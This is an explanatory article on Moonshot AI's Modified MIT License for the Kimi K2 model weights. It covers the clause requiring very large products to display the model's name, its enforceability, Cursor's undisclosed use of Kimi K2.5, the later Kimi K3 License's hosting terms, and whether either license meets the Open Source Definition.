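# The Modified MIT License for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Weights

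## What the license says and how its display clause works

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its language model Kimi K2 under the Modified MIT License in July 2025. The license adds one paragraph to the MIT License, a short and widely used software license. That paragraph, the display clause, requires the maker of a commercial product that uses the model to show the name "Kimi K2" on the product's user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly active users or earns more than 20 million US dollars a month. Moonshot kept the clause for its 2026 K2 models, changing little except the name to be shown, and wrote a different license for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

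### The release and the ordinary MIT License

On 11 July, the day of the release, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) described Moonshot in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* as a two-year-old Chinese AI lab. The company has grown quickly since, with annual recurring revenue above $100 million and a valuation of $18 billion in April 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026).

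Moonshot AI published two versions of the model. Its announcement, *Kimi K2*, describes Kimi-K2-Base as the foundation model, for researchers and builders who want to fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes). Kimi-K2-Instruct has had additional training and is ready for chat and for tasks in which the model uses software tools. Each has one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Willison counted 958.52 gigabytes of Instruct files and thought K2 might be the largest open-weight model yet; DeepSeek's V3, an earlier Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters.

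The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, describe them in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) as the formula by which a computer turns an input into an output. Separate software has to read the weights and carry out the arithmetic, but such software is usually easy to write or replace. Whoever has the weights can therefore run and alter the model without the help of the company that trained it. A model is "open-weight" if anyone can download its weights, whatever the license and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data.

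Most of the license is the standard MIT text. It lets anyone who obtains a copy "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" the software free of charge, provided that all copies or substantial portions include the copyright and permission notices. A paragraph in capitals then disclaims all warranties and liability. The ordinary MIT License ends there and grants the same rights to individuals and to companies of any size.

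The standard MIT text refers only to "this software and associated documentation files" and does not mention weights. Moonshot AI addressed this outside the license, in the model card (the page describing a model) for its September 2025 update, *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*. The card places both the code and the weights under the Modified MIT License.

"Modified MIT" is Moonshot's own label, and other developers use it for quite different terms. The French company Mistral released its coding model Devstral 2 under a "modified MIT" license in December 2025. Willison (2026) quotes the modification in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*: a company whose consolidated monthly revenue exceeds $20 million has no rights under the license. Moonshot's license gives large companies the same rights as other users but adds a display requirement.

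### Whom the clause binds

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which accompanies the weights, ends with an added paragraph after the warranty disclaimer. The paragraph is a single sentence beginning "Our only modification part is that". If the software, or a derivative work of it, "is used for any of your commercial products or services" and the product or service passes one of the two thresholds, its maker must "prominently display" the name.

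The clause does not require users to pay a fee or ask permission. They also do not have to report user numbers or revenue to Moonshot, submit to audits, or publish their changes to the model. Commercial users below the thresholds only have to keep the copyright and permission notices, as under the standard MIT License.

The thresholds are also high. Twenty million dollars a month is $240 million a year, more than double the $100 million in recurring revenue that Moonshot itself had only recently passed in April 2026.

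If a company sells a writing assistant that runs on Kimi K2 and earns $25 million a month, the company must display the model's name. This is true even if the assistant has only 50,000 customers, because the word "or" joins the two thresholds and passing either is enough. The revenue threshold applies to the revenue of the whole product, regardless of how much of it the model accounts for.

A company that earns $25 million a month in total, but only $1 million from its one Kimi-based product, does not have to meet the display requirement as long as that product has no more than 100 million users. The thresholds apply to products or services "that have" so many users or so much revenue, not to the firm as a whole. Under Mistral's Devstral license, the same company would have no right to use the model. The answer is less certain if the $1 million product is an add-on inside a suite that customers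 buy under one brand and open with one login. Moonshot could then say that the suite is the product and that it earns $25 million. The license does not define a product, so a company has some room to decide what counts as one.

It is harder to tell whether the clause applies to a free app with 120 million monthly users. The app exceeds the user threshold, and its lack of revenue does not exempt it. But the clause covers only *commercial* products, and Moonshot left that word undefined too. An app that carries advertising or steers people towards a paid version is commercial in any ordinary sense. An app that a charity gives away without advertising probably is not. If a company gives an app away at a loss to win a market, the wording does not settle whether the app is commercial, although a court would easily find a commercial purpose.

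The license does not specify whether to count users by device or by person, and 120 million devices may belong to 90 million people. It also sets no averaging period, so a product that earns $22 million in December and $15 million in January seems to need the label for one month and not the next.

### "Used for" and "derivative works"

These cases assume that the product clearly runs on Kimi. Three days after the release, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Stefano Maffulli (2025) asked subscribers to a public mailing list of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the Open Source Definition, what they thought of the modification. "Badgeware" is software whose license obliges users to display the original author's name or logo. Much of the discussion concerned what the clause meant.

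In a reply in that thread, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, doubted that the phrase "used for" was idiomatic English and called it "inherently confusing" (Fontana, 2025). On a narrow reading, it covers a product that contains the model, such as a chatbot that sends its users' questions to Kimi. On a wide reading, it also covers a product made with the model's help. A payroll program whose engineers wrote some of the code with Kimi would then have to display the name once it earned enough, even though its customers never used the model.

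In reply to Fontana, Moming Duan, who studies the licensing of AI models, asked about a case closer to the daily work of AI companies (Duan, 2025). A developer uses Kimi only to clean a dataset, then trains a separate model on the result. The new model contains none of Kimi's weights, but Kimi was used for it in the ordinary sense of the word.

Duan also asked what "derivative works" meant here. In copyright law, a derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation of a novel. A model fine-tuned from Kimi's weights is the most natural candidate, since its training starts from those weights and adjusts them. There is little agreement beyond that. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) write that for an open-weight model the term might cover fine-tuned versions, the text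 a model produces, other models trained on that text, and systems in which several models work together. For ordinary software, they note, lawyers have a fairly settled idea of what modifying or linking a program means. Moonshot used the software term without adapting it to model weights.

The sublicensing right makes counting users even more awkward, as Duan pointed out. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Kimi and sublicenses the result to twenty companies, each with an app that has six million users, for a total of 120 million. Read literally, the clause binds none of the twenty, because it refers to "your" products and each company's product is far below the threshold. It is unclear whether the developer has a "product" with 120 million users.

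It is also unclear whose products the word "your" covers. The license applies to people who obtain a copy of the software. A company that uses Kimi through a hosting firm, which runs the weights itself, never obtains a copy. If anyone has accepted the license, it is the hosting firm, but the product with the users belongs to the firm's customer. Companies commonly use trillion-parameter models this way, and the question arose when the coding company Cursor built on a later Kimi model.

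### What the maker must display

The license fixes the words to be displayed and requires that they be prominent, but it doesn't specify size, position or duration. A name beside the box where users type their questions would surely qualify, and a line in the footer of a settings page hardly would, but companies have to use their judgment about placements in between.

Fontana could not tell what kind of statement the clause required. A product's maker might comply by stating that it used Kimi K2, or it might have to display "Kimi K2" on the screen as though that were its own brand. A company that has spent heavily on its own name would find the first reading much easier to accept.

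The clause may also harm Moonshot's own interests. Josh Berkus (2025) remarked in the thread that it seemed unwise "in terms of preserving control over Kimi's trademark". Berkus did not elaborate, but the worry is familiar. A trademark identifies where a product comes from, and its owner is expected to monitor the goods that carry it. Moonshot requires others to display its product's name on their own products, but reserves no control over the quality of those products or how much they have changed the model.

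Some products have no user interface, and Kevin Fleming (2025) objected that a maker needs one to comply with the clause. Fleming suggested limiting the duty to products that have an interface. Rob Landley (2025) then asked what would happen if somebody turned a product with an interface into a shared library, a component that other programs call and that has no interface of its own, and what would happen if a separate program with an interface then used the library. The clause as written doesn't make clear what a business that sells only raw access to a model must do, and such a business can be very large, though nobody would expect a court to make it build a screen just to display a name.

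The name that licensees must display has changed with the models. The license file for K2 Thinking, a reasoning model released in November 2025, still has "Kimi K2". For K2.5, in January 2026, Moonshot changed the name to "Kimi K2.5" and kept the rest of the sentence, as the text Willison quotes shows. K2.6 followed in April with the same thresholds and the required credit changed to "Kimi K2.6", The Decoder reported. Moonshot also released K2.7 Code, a coding model built on K2.6, under the Modified MIT License, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Kimi (Moonshot AI)*, an online encyclopedia entry on systems-analysis.ru, says that licensees of the K2 models must display the applicable model name. A large company that upgrades from K2.5 to K2.6 therefore has to change its label, and one that runs both in the same product apparently has to show both names.

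### What a breach would mean

The license sets no penalty for a breach. It also has no clause that ends the license after a breach, no period for correcting one, and no choice of governing law or courts. If a company passed a threshold and didn't display the "Kimi K2" name, Moonshot's remedies would depend on general law. Most of the legal analysis so far is American.

American courts distinguish between conditions and covenants in a copyright license. A condition limits the permission itself, so someone who breaks it is copying without a license and infringes copyright. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission. If someone breaks it, the license remains in force and the owner can sue only for breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley trace the distinction through three appeals. In *Sun Microsystems v. Microsoft* (1999), the Ninth Circuit distinguished the two kinds of term.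 *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the precedent most helpful to Moonshot, because the Federal Circuit held that the terms of an open-source license, including attribution, were enforceable copyright conditions. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is less helpful, because the Ninth Circuit ruled that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the term has some connection with the owner's rights under copyright, such as the right to copy or distribute the work.

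The display clause is hard to classify under this scheme. The MIT text grants its permissions "subject to the following conditions" and then requires users to keep the notices. If Moonshot had put the new sentence directly after that requirement, it would have been a condition on its face. Instead, the sentence follows the warranty disclaimer and uses "you shall", the wording lawyers use for promises. Moonshot could answer that the sentence still comes after the words "the following conditions", and that the company showed it meant to change the terms of the permission by calling the sentence a modification of the license.

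Moonshot would have more trouble with the test in *MDY*, because showing a name on a screen is neither copying nor distributing the weights. The authors' credits in *Jacobsen* belonged with the copied files, but a company that runs Kimi on its own servers may never distribute a copy. The company does have to copy the weights onto those servers, and Moonshot could plausibly argue that it permits this copying only for those who display the name. Still, the clause seems better read as a promise.

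The difference would affect the remedy. In an infringement case, Moonshot could ask a court to forbid further use of the model, a serious threat to a product that depends on it. In a contract case, Moonshot would ordinarily have to prove how much money it lost because the label was missing, which is hard to estimate.

All of this assumes that copyright protects the weights, and Henderson and Lemley think it probably does not. Copyright in the United States requires a human author, and in March 2023 guidance the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley apply the comparison to training, where developers choose the data and the method but an automated process, not a person, sets the billions of individual values. They add that the weights are functional because they are a procedure for turning inputs into outputs,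 and the copyright statute excludes procedures and methods of operation.

A respectable argument for copyright in model weights compares them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Courts protect object code even though no human writes it directly and few can read it, and copying a model's weights whole looks rather like copying a program whole. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of source code written by a programmer, while weights have no such human original. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether trainers become authors of the weights by choosing the data, algorithms and parameters. It adds that the weights may also be a compressed copy of the training data, or a derivative work of it. Under that theory the weights would be subject to copyright, but much of it would belong to whoever wrote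 the data, a result Moonshot would be unlikely to welcome. Chae and colleagues (2026) found no settled precedent, though they too thought protection unlikely.

Copyright in the accompanying code is more secure than copyright in the weights, but it is of little use here because a company can run the weights without using much of Moonshot's code. Moonshot recommends running K2 on any of four general-purpose programs, including vLLM and SGLang.

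If copyright does not protect the weights, Moonshot can rely only on contract, which requires the user's agreement. Chae and colleagues explain that courts ordinarily treat an open-source license as a one-sided grant, which takes effect without anyone's assent because the user would otherwise have no right to copy. Without copyright, the user needs no permission, so Moonshot would have to show that the user had agreed to the clause. Meta makes people click to accept its terms before they download its Llama models from the official source. Moonshot's model card for K2 gives commands that fetch and start the model directly, and names the license further down the page. Still, most American courts will hold a user to terms that the user had reasonable notice of. A large company that takes the weights from Moonshot's own page, and has lawyers to read the license file next to them, would struggle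 to argue that it had no notice.

Henderson and Lemley observe that people regularly re-upload models with the license terms altered or missing. The standard MIT wording may make Kimi K2's display clause easier to leave out, since it requires copies to carry "this permission notice", and the clause, which follows the disclaimer, is arguably not part of that notice. A company that took its weights from such a copy and never saw the clause would not have promised Moonshot anything.

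## Why Moonshot released the weights, and how the clause was applied

Moonshot has said publicly why it released Kimi K2's weights, but it appears never to have explained why it added the display clause.

### The reasons for the release

In K2's technical report, Moonshot AI states that it released the model "to facilitate future research and applications of agentic intelligence", meaning a model's ability to plan and act, for instance by using software tools. Nearly any developer could give this reason for any open release, and it does not explain why a company that sells access to its models would give them to competitors.

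A Moonshot engineer was franker in a personal blog post that July. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, linked to the Chinese original and quoted parts of a machine translation. The engineer is probably Justin Wong. KrASIA names him as the author of a post on the same theme, that AI should produce finished things such as spreadsheets instead of only conversation. The engineer gave three reasons for releasing the weights.

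The engineer's first reason was reputation, because K2 would have drawn far less attention as a closed service. Moonshot was spending about 200 million yuan a month on advertising and user acquisition in autumn 2024, according to *fast-following the Moonshot* (2025), an essay that quotes a longer translation of the post. Then its rival DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, and DeepSeek's daily users rose to 17 times Moonshot's. Moonshot stopped buying traffic in spring 2025. The engineer wrote that DeepSeek had proved that "power under the hood is the best marketing".

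Releasing the weights also let outside developers do work that the engineer thought Moonshot's small team could not have managed. Within 24 hours of the release, they had adapted K2 to MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, and had compressed the weights to four bits each to save memory.

The last reason is that releasing the weights forces the developer to improve the model itself. A company with a closed chatbot can hide a mediocre model behind what the engineer called hacky pipelines, with ten models behind one entry point and hundreds of classifiers sorting the requests, because users see only the answers. Once the weights are public, anyone can load the same files and check whether they reach the published scores.

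This is one employee's account, though it fits Moonshot's situation better than the technical report does. It explains why Moonshot published the weights more fully than why the license was so generous. A research-only license would have let outsiders check K2's scores. Free commercial use makes more sense as a way to win reputation and outside help, since companies are more likely to adopt and improve a model that they may sell. The engineer did not seem worried about competition from them, and promised to harangue Moonshot's own product team if somebody made a better product with K2.

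Open weights also relieve Moonshot's shortage of computing power, which the post does not mention. According to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), Moonshot had to tighten the quotas on its paid API after releasing K2.5. Some business customers offered to commit to spending tens of millions of dollars in exchange for priority. Other hosts can serve the customers Moonshot lacks the capacity for, but the K2 license does not require them to pay Moonshot.

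### Guesses about the display clause

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* offers the best-known explanation of the clause, a conjecture that it "may reflect concerns" about American companies that put cheap Chinese models into their products without saying so. The article offers no evidence from Moonshot, and the clause applies to companies from any country.

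The engineer's remarks on reputation suggest a simpler motive. If Moonshot released K2 partly to become known, it would want its name on the products that most people see. A credit in a product with 100 million users would be free advertising on a scale that Moonshot used to pay for. This is also a guess, but it would explain the high thresholds, since a credit in a small company's app would bring little publicity. The two explanations are compatible, and the most prominent case under the clause fits both.

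### Cursor and Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, launched a coding model, Composer 2, on 19 March 2026. According to VentureBeat, Cursor called the model "frontier-level coding intelligence" and presented it as evidence that the company was a serious AI research lab. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

Cursor had commercial reasons to want its own model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that the company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which leaves it little freedom to set prices. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal test, against 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cost much less to use. But a Kimi label in the interface would have weakened the claim that Cursor was now a lab in its own right.

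A developer who goes by Fynn found the base model within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy server, a program that relays data between an application and the internet and can record it. One outgoing request contained the model identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in plain text. Anysphere is Cursor's parent company, "kimi-k2p5" stands for Kimi K2.5, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. BestHub, a site for developers, reports that Composer 2 and Kimi also had the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads.

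Moonshot employees then questioned on X whether Cursor was complying with the license, but later deleted their posts. BestHub reports that one of them, Yulun Du, who leads pretraining at Moonshot, demanded both compliance and payment. BestHub is not a careful source (it calls a Cursor vice president a co-founder), and the K2.5 license does not require payment.

By 21 March Cursor had confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. Cursor maintained that it complied with the license through the terms of its inference partner, the company that runs the model for it. Its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged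 that the launch post did not mention Kimi and promised to be clearer about the origins of future models.

Moonshot's public position then became friendly. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Moonshot said through its Kimi account that Cursor's use was authorized through a commercial partnership facilitated by Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others.

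### Whether Cursor owed the label

BestHub and *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* both put Cursor's revenue at more than $2 billion a year, or roughly $167 million a month, over eight times the license's monthly threshold of $20 million. The figure includes what customers pay to use other companies' models in the editor, but that probably does not matter, because the threshold applies to the whole product, here the editor. Even if Composer 2 counted as a separate product, it would need only 12 percent of Cursor's revenue to pass the threshold.

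Robinson's point about computing power does not help Cursor either. The display clause sets no minimum share that must come from Kimi, and a model made by further training Kimi's weights is the clearest candidate for a derivative work.

Cursor's better defense is the agreement with the host, Fireworks, but its strength depends on how Fireworks obtained K2.5. If Fireworks had only the public license, it could sublicense the model to Cursor but could not release Cursor from a duty that Moonshot had imposed, because a company can ordinarily pass on only the rights it has. Cursor would then have had to argue that the license never bound it because it never obtained a copy of the weights. That argument is weaker for a company that has trained its own version of the model than for one that only sends questions to a host.

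If Fireworks had a separate contract with Moonshot, that would resolve the difficulty. As the owner of the rights to the weights, Moonshot could license them to different people on different terms, including letting Fireworks serve customers without the label. Moonshot's statement about a commercial partnership suggests an arrangement of this kind. But the terms are not public, so it is unclear whether they waived the label, whether they were in place before the launch, or whether Moonshot received any money. "Authorized" could mean that Cursor had met the requirement to display the label or that Moonshot had chosen not to insist on it.

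No court ruled on any of this. The case shows how much enforcement depends on luck. An outsider discovered the base model because Cursor had left the word "kimi" in an identifier. With a neutral name, Cursor might have kept the secret for longer, though a comparison of tokenizers could still have revealed it. Publicity then led Cursor to name the base model within about two days, and a lawsuit would hardly have worked that quickly.

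Cursor released its next model, Composer 2.5, on 18 May 2026 and again named Kimi. Its web page about the model states that the company built it on the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) as Composer 2, "Moonshot's Kimi K2.5". However, that page isn't part of the product's user interface, where the license requires the name to appear. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), the editor's menu lists the model as "cursor-composer-2-5", with no mention of Kimi. Handy AI also reports that Cursor's own training by then made up 85 percent of the total computing power. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and a model trained that way would not need to credit Kimi.

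Moonshot did not react by changing the clause for K2.6, which it released a month after the dispute. The change came with Kimi K3.

### The Kimi K3 License

Moonshot first offered K3 in mid-July 2026, only through its own service. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. Willison (2026) noted that the license is no longer called "modified MIT".

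The Kimi K3 License from Moonshot AI still lets people use, change and sell the model without paying a fee in most cases. Unlike the MIT text, it expressly covers the weights. It keeps the display requirement and its thresholds, but the name to display is "Kimi K3". It also adds an important provision on companies that sell access to models.

The license calls this business "Model as a Service" and defines it as giving third parties access to run or fine-tune a language model in a way that lets them exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The standard example is a company that lets programmers send any request to a hosted model. The definition excludes end-user products that contain the model only within specific features or harnesses (the software around a model that directs its work), such as a tax program that uses K3 to explain a form. It also excludes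 services that only relay requests to models hosted by somebody else. A general chatbot is harder to classify because it is an end-user product, but its users can type whatever they want.

If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. The number is the same as in the display clause, but it works very differently:

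| | Display duty (K2, kept for K3) | Separate agreement (new in K3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Makers of any commercial product that uses the model | Groups with a Model as a Service business |
| Revenue counted | One product or service | The company and all its affiliates |
| Threshold | $20 million in a month | $20 million in 12 months |
| Same threshold per year | $240 million | $20 million |
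| What the company must do | Show the model's name | Reach an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |

The yearly threshold is one-twelfth of the old one, and far more revenue counts toward it. Suppose a group earns $2 million a month in total, mostly from selling hardware, and also runs a small hosting business. Under the K2 license, it could host the model if it kept the copyright and permission notices. Under the K3 License, it must negotiate before hosting K3, even though K3 has not yet earned it any money.

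The duty also extends beyond hosting, because the text requires an agreement before K3 is used for "any commercial purpose". A cloud company that hosts only other developers' models would apparently need one even to answer its own customers' questions with K3. Interconnected, a blog, describes the duty more narrowly, as a restriction on reselling K3 as a cloud service.

The license has two exemptions from both the display duty and the requirement for a separate agreement. One is for internal use, which the license defines as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. A bank whose analysts use K3 to write notes that stay inside the bank is exempt. If the analysts send K3's text to clients, the bank is probably no longer exempt, but it still doesn't need a separate agreement unless it belongs to a group that sells model access.

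The other exemption covers anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's official products or its "certified inference partners". A coding company that gets K3 from a certified host therefore does not have to show the name, however much it earns, which settles for K3 the question the Cursor case left open for K2.5. Moonshot has not said it had Cursor in mind, but the exemption matches Cursor's defense. The display duty also matters much less now, since it falls mainly on large products whose makers run K3 themselves. The license does not specify how a host becomes certified, or whether signing the separate agreement is enough.

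The K3 License also gives Moonshot a stronger legal position than the K2 license did. It puts both duties in a numbered list introduced by the words "subject to the following conditions", so a court could more easily treat a breach as copyright infringement, if copyright protects the weights at all. A host that signs an agreement with Moonshot is bound by it even if copyright does not protect the weights.

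### What Moonshot gains from the hosts

The license does not explain the new requirement, but the commercial logic is fairly clear. Scientific American describes open release as a way to turn other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage. Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted K3, but hosts with spare capacity could. Requiring an agreement lets Moonshot ask for a share of the revenue, all of which those hosts could keep under the K2 license.

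*Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, a Channel Insider article citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their cloud platforms. Moonshot wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3-related services. Three people familiar with the talks said Moonshot had discussed similar terms with other large customers. The parties had not reached an agreement, and the talks could still fail.

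Few sizable hosts can avoid such negotiations. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A commenter on Moonshot AI's page for K3 estimated that the hardware alone costs around $1 million. A company with $10 million in revenue could buy that hardware, so the commenter overstated the case in arguing that no company below the threshold could run the model. The commenter's stronger point was that hosts have high revenue even when they make little profit, so a successful host will soon need Moonshot's permission. The commenter saw this as the reason every provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, charged about the same for K3. Another commenter thought it natural for Moonshot to protect an expensive model from very large companies that would profit from it.

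The required agreement also creates a political risk that the K2 license did not. An American host could download and serve K2 without dealing with Moonshot. To serve K3, it has to sign a contract with a Chinese company and perhaps pay it, which the US government could forbid. Interconnected warned of "new US ban risks" in its headline for this reason, and Channel Insider also expected American policy and worries about data to complicate any deal. If the government blocked such contracts, large American hosts could not lawfully offer K3 under its license, even though they could still download the weights for free.

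Moonshot released the weights of its newest flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026 without returning to the Modified MIT License. The model builds on K3 with more training for coding, financial research and long tasks. As with K3, customers could use it through Moonshot's own service before the weights came out, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page labels the license "kimi-k3.1-pro", but the label alone does not show whether the terms for hosts match K3's.

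## Whether the license counts as open source

In its technical report, Moonshot ranked Kimi K2 among the most capable "open-source" language models. AI companies often use that term for any model whose weights people can download. Programmers usually use it for software whose license meets the ten criteria of the Open Source Definition (OSD). The Open Source Initiative (OSI) approves licenses that meet the definition, and it has approved the standard MIT License. It has not ruled on Moonshot's version, and nobody seems to have asked it to.

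Three criteria in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) bear directly on the display clause. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group. Criterion 6 forbids restrictions on using the program in a specific field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. Criterion 10, on technology neutrality, forbids any term "predicated on any individual technology or style of interface".

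The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives the reasons for each criterion, although the annotations are not part of the definition. Criterion 5 is meant to stop licenses from "locking anybody out of the process", and criterion 6 is mainly meant to stop them from excluding commercial users. Criterion 10 is meant for licenses that require people to click to accept the terms, because programmers may reuse code in settings without a graphical interface.

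### The discussion on the OSI's mailing list

When Maffulli raised the clause on the OSI's license-discuss list in July 2025, people on other forums were already calling it an extra restriction incompatible with the Open Source Definition. Maffulli wrote in a personal capacity and did not ask for a formal review, so the replies are the opinions of people who know licenses well, and none of them binds the OSI.

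Fleming thought the clause violated criterion 6, criterion 10 or both, because a product needs a user interface to comply. For example, a company that builds Kimi into factory controllers without screens would have nowhere to display the name once its sales passed $20 million a month. On a literal reading, it then couldn't use the model in that field. Fleming proposed exempting products without an interface, which would remove the violation.

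The clause is somewhat more neutral than this suggests, since it does not call for a graphical interface. A command-line program can print "Kimi K2" as easily as a web page can. But a voice assistant has an interface that cannot display anything, and a component that only other programs call has no user interface. The annotations to criterion 10 mention reused code that runs without a graphical screen, so Fleming's objection to the existing wording seems sound. Landley's question about a product that becomes a shared library matters for fixing that wording, because a reworded clause would have to specify whose interface counts.

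Fontana's "general intuition" was also that the clause did not conform, partly because even a well-drafted version, such as Fleming's rewording aimed for, would treat "a certain class of big powerful company" differently from everyone else. Fontana was unsure whether criteria 5 and 6 allow that, but pointed out that some differential treatment is clearly acceptable. For example, version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), a widely used open-source license, requires people who distribute a program to supply its source code, and gives noncommercial distributors an additional way to do so.

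Duan objected to the wider habit of adapting software licenses for models, saying it was "creating a quagmire of legal noncompliance". Duan listed two other "modified MIT" licenses, one for OpenAI's GPT-2 and one for a text-recognition model called PuHui OCR. The OSD doesn't forbid developers from writing new licenses. Still, a company whose lawyers have approved the MIT License can't rely on that approval for a "Modified MIT License", as Mistral's very different terms for Devstral show.

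### Precedents for a compulsory credit

Standard open-source licenses have required visible notices for decades. *Open-source badgeware* (Corbet, 2007) cites two examples. GPLv2 normally requires anyone who modifies an interactive program to make it show copyright and warranty notices when it starts. Early versions of the BSD license had an advertising clause, which required any advertisement that mentioned the software to credit its developer.

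Badgeware is a closer comparison. SugarCRM, a company that made customer-management software, required a 106-by-23-pixel "Powered by SugarCRM" logo on every screen of any program derived from its code, even if the program had an unrelated purpose. Corbet reports that critics objected under three criteria. They cited criterion 3, which requires a license to allow derived works, because developers could not remove the logo. They cited criterion 6 because the logo kept the code out of programs without a graphical interface and would have filled much of a phone's screen. They also cited criterion 10, which requires a license to be technology-neutral, because the license prescribed a particular kind of display. SugarCRM eventually replaced the license with version 3 of the GPL.

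The objection about derived works applies less strongly to Moonshot's clause, because Kimi's weights contain no logo, developers may alter them however they like, and the maker of the product decides where the name goes.

The OSI has approved one badgeware license of this type, the Common Public Attribution License (CPAL) from Socialtext, a wiki software company. The Register's *OSI approves 'badgeware' license* (2007) describes the decision as a shock because some OSI leaders had been attacking companies that called themselves open source while using unapproved attribution licenses. According to Corbet, the OSI's license committee could not reach a recommendation. The committee's chair, Russ Nelson, personally favored giving attribution requirements "another chance in a simpler license", and the board agreed.

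The CPAL lets a developer require "a prominent display" of its credit each time somebody starts the program. Moonshot uses nearly the same words, so a compulsory, prominent credit cannot by itself disqualify a license. But Socialtext limited the requirement more than Moonshot did. The credit phrase can have at most ten words, it only has to appear at startup, and no credit is required if the user reaches the code without a graphical interface. The relevant interface is the one through which the end user accesses the code, even when the code is part of a larger work. Moonshot could have borrowed this wording, which would meet Fleming's objection and largely answer Landley's question.

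The CPAL also reserves the trademarks in the credit to their owners, and Corbet worried that an owner could refuse permission to use a mark that the license requires people to show. A reader of his article replied that courts would probably infer permission. Moonshot's license doesn't mention trademarks, so its users also depend on courts to infer permission. Criterion 4 of the OSD lets a developer require modified versions to carry a different name, so that nobody blames the original authors for other people's changes. Moonshot requires the same name, which strengthens Berkus's worry about its trademark.

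### A duty that only large businesses bear

None of these precedents quite covers Moonshot's thresholds. The notice requirements in GPLv2, the early BSD license and the CPAL apply to licensees of any size, so they support requiring a credit from everyone, but not necessarily from large businesses alone.

A defender of the clause could answer that Moonshot requires less than Socialtext did. If the OSI accepts a license that makes every user display a credit, it would be odd to reject one that exempts nearly all of them. No company is worse off under Moonshot's thresholds than it would be if everyone had to display the credit.

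Under the OSD, an obligation that is acceptable when it applies to everyone can still be discriminatory when it applies only to some users. GPLv2, for example, requires everyone who distributes a modified program to share the source code. A license that imposed this duty only on the citizens of one country would burden fewer people, but it would plainly fail criterion 5, which prohibits discrimination against persons or groups.

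Fontana's example from GPLv2 partly supports Moonshot, because it shows that an open-source license may distinguish between commercial and noncommercial activity. But that distinction depends on how somebody distributes a copy, so even a giant company can use the noncommercial option if it gives copies away. Under Moonshot's clause, two companies can use Kimi in the same way, and only the one whose product sells better must show the name. A company can also become subject to this requirement just because its sales have grown, without changing how it uses Kimi.

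Whether the license meets the criterion depends largely on what "discriminate" means. The annotations are concerned with people being excluded, and Moonshot's license excludes no one who has a screen on which to display the name. A business with $240 million a year in revenue from one product can easily add two words to it, although Cursor's reticence suggests that the words may have a commercial cost. But the criterion itself is not limited to exclusion, and unequal terms are discrimination in the ordinary sense of the word.

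On balance, the K2 license as written does not meet the OSD, because it assumes that the product has an interface. If Moonshot fixed that and required the credit from everyone, the license would be much like the CPAL and would probably pass. If Moonshot fixed the interface problem but kept the thresholds, the outcome would be uncertain, though the wording of criterion 5 favors the critics.

The Kimi K3 License is easier to judge because it conflicts with criterion 7 of the Open Source Definition, which requires the rights to reach every recipient without "execution of an additional license". Under the K3 license, a large group that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially.

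### How others classify the license

Willison, who has followed Moonshot's licenses since the first K2 release, does not treat them as open source. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) calls the K2 license a "janky modified version of the MIT license" and carries a tag that Willison reserves for licenses of supposedly open models and software "that don't match the OSI definition".

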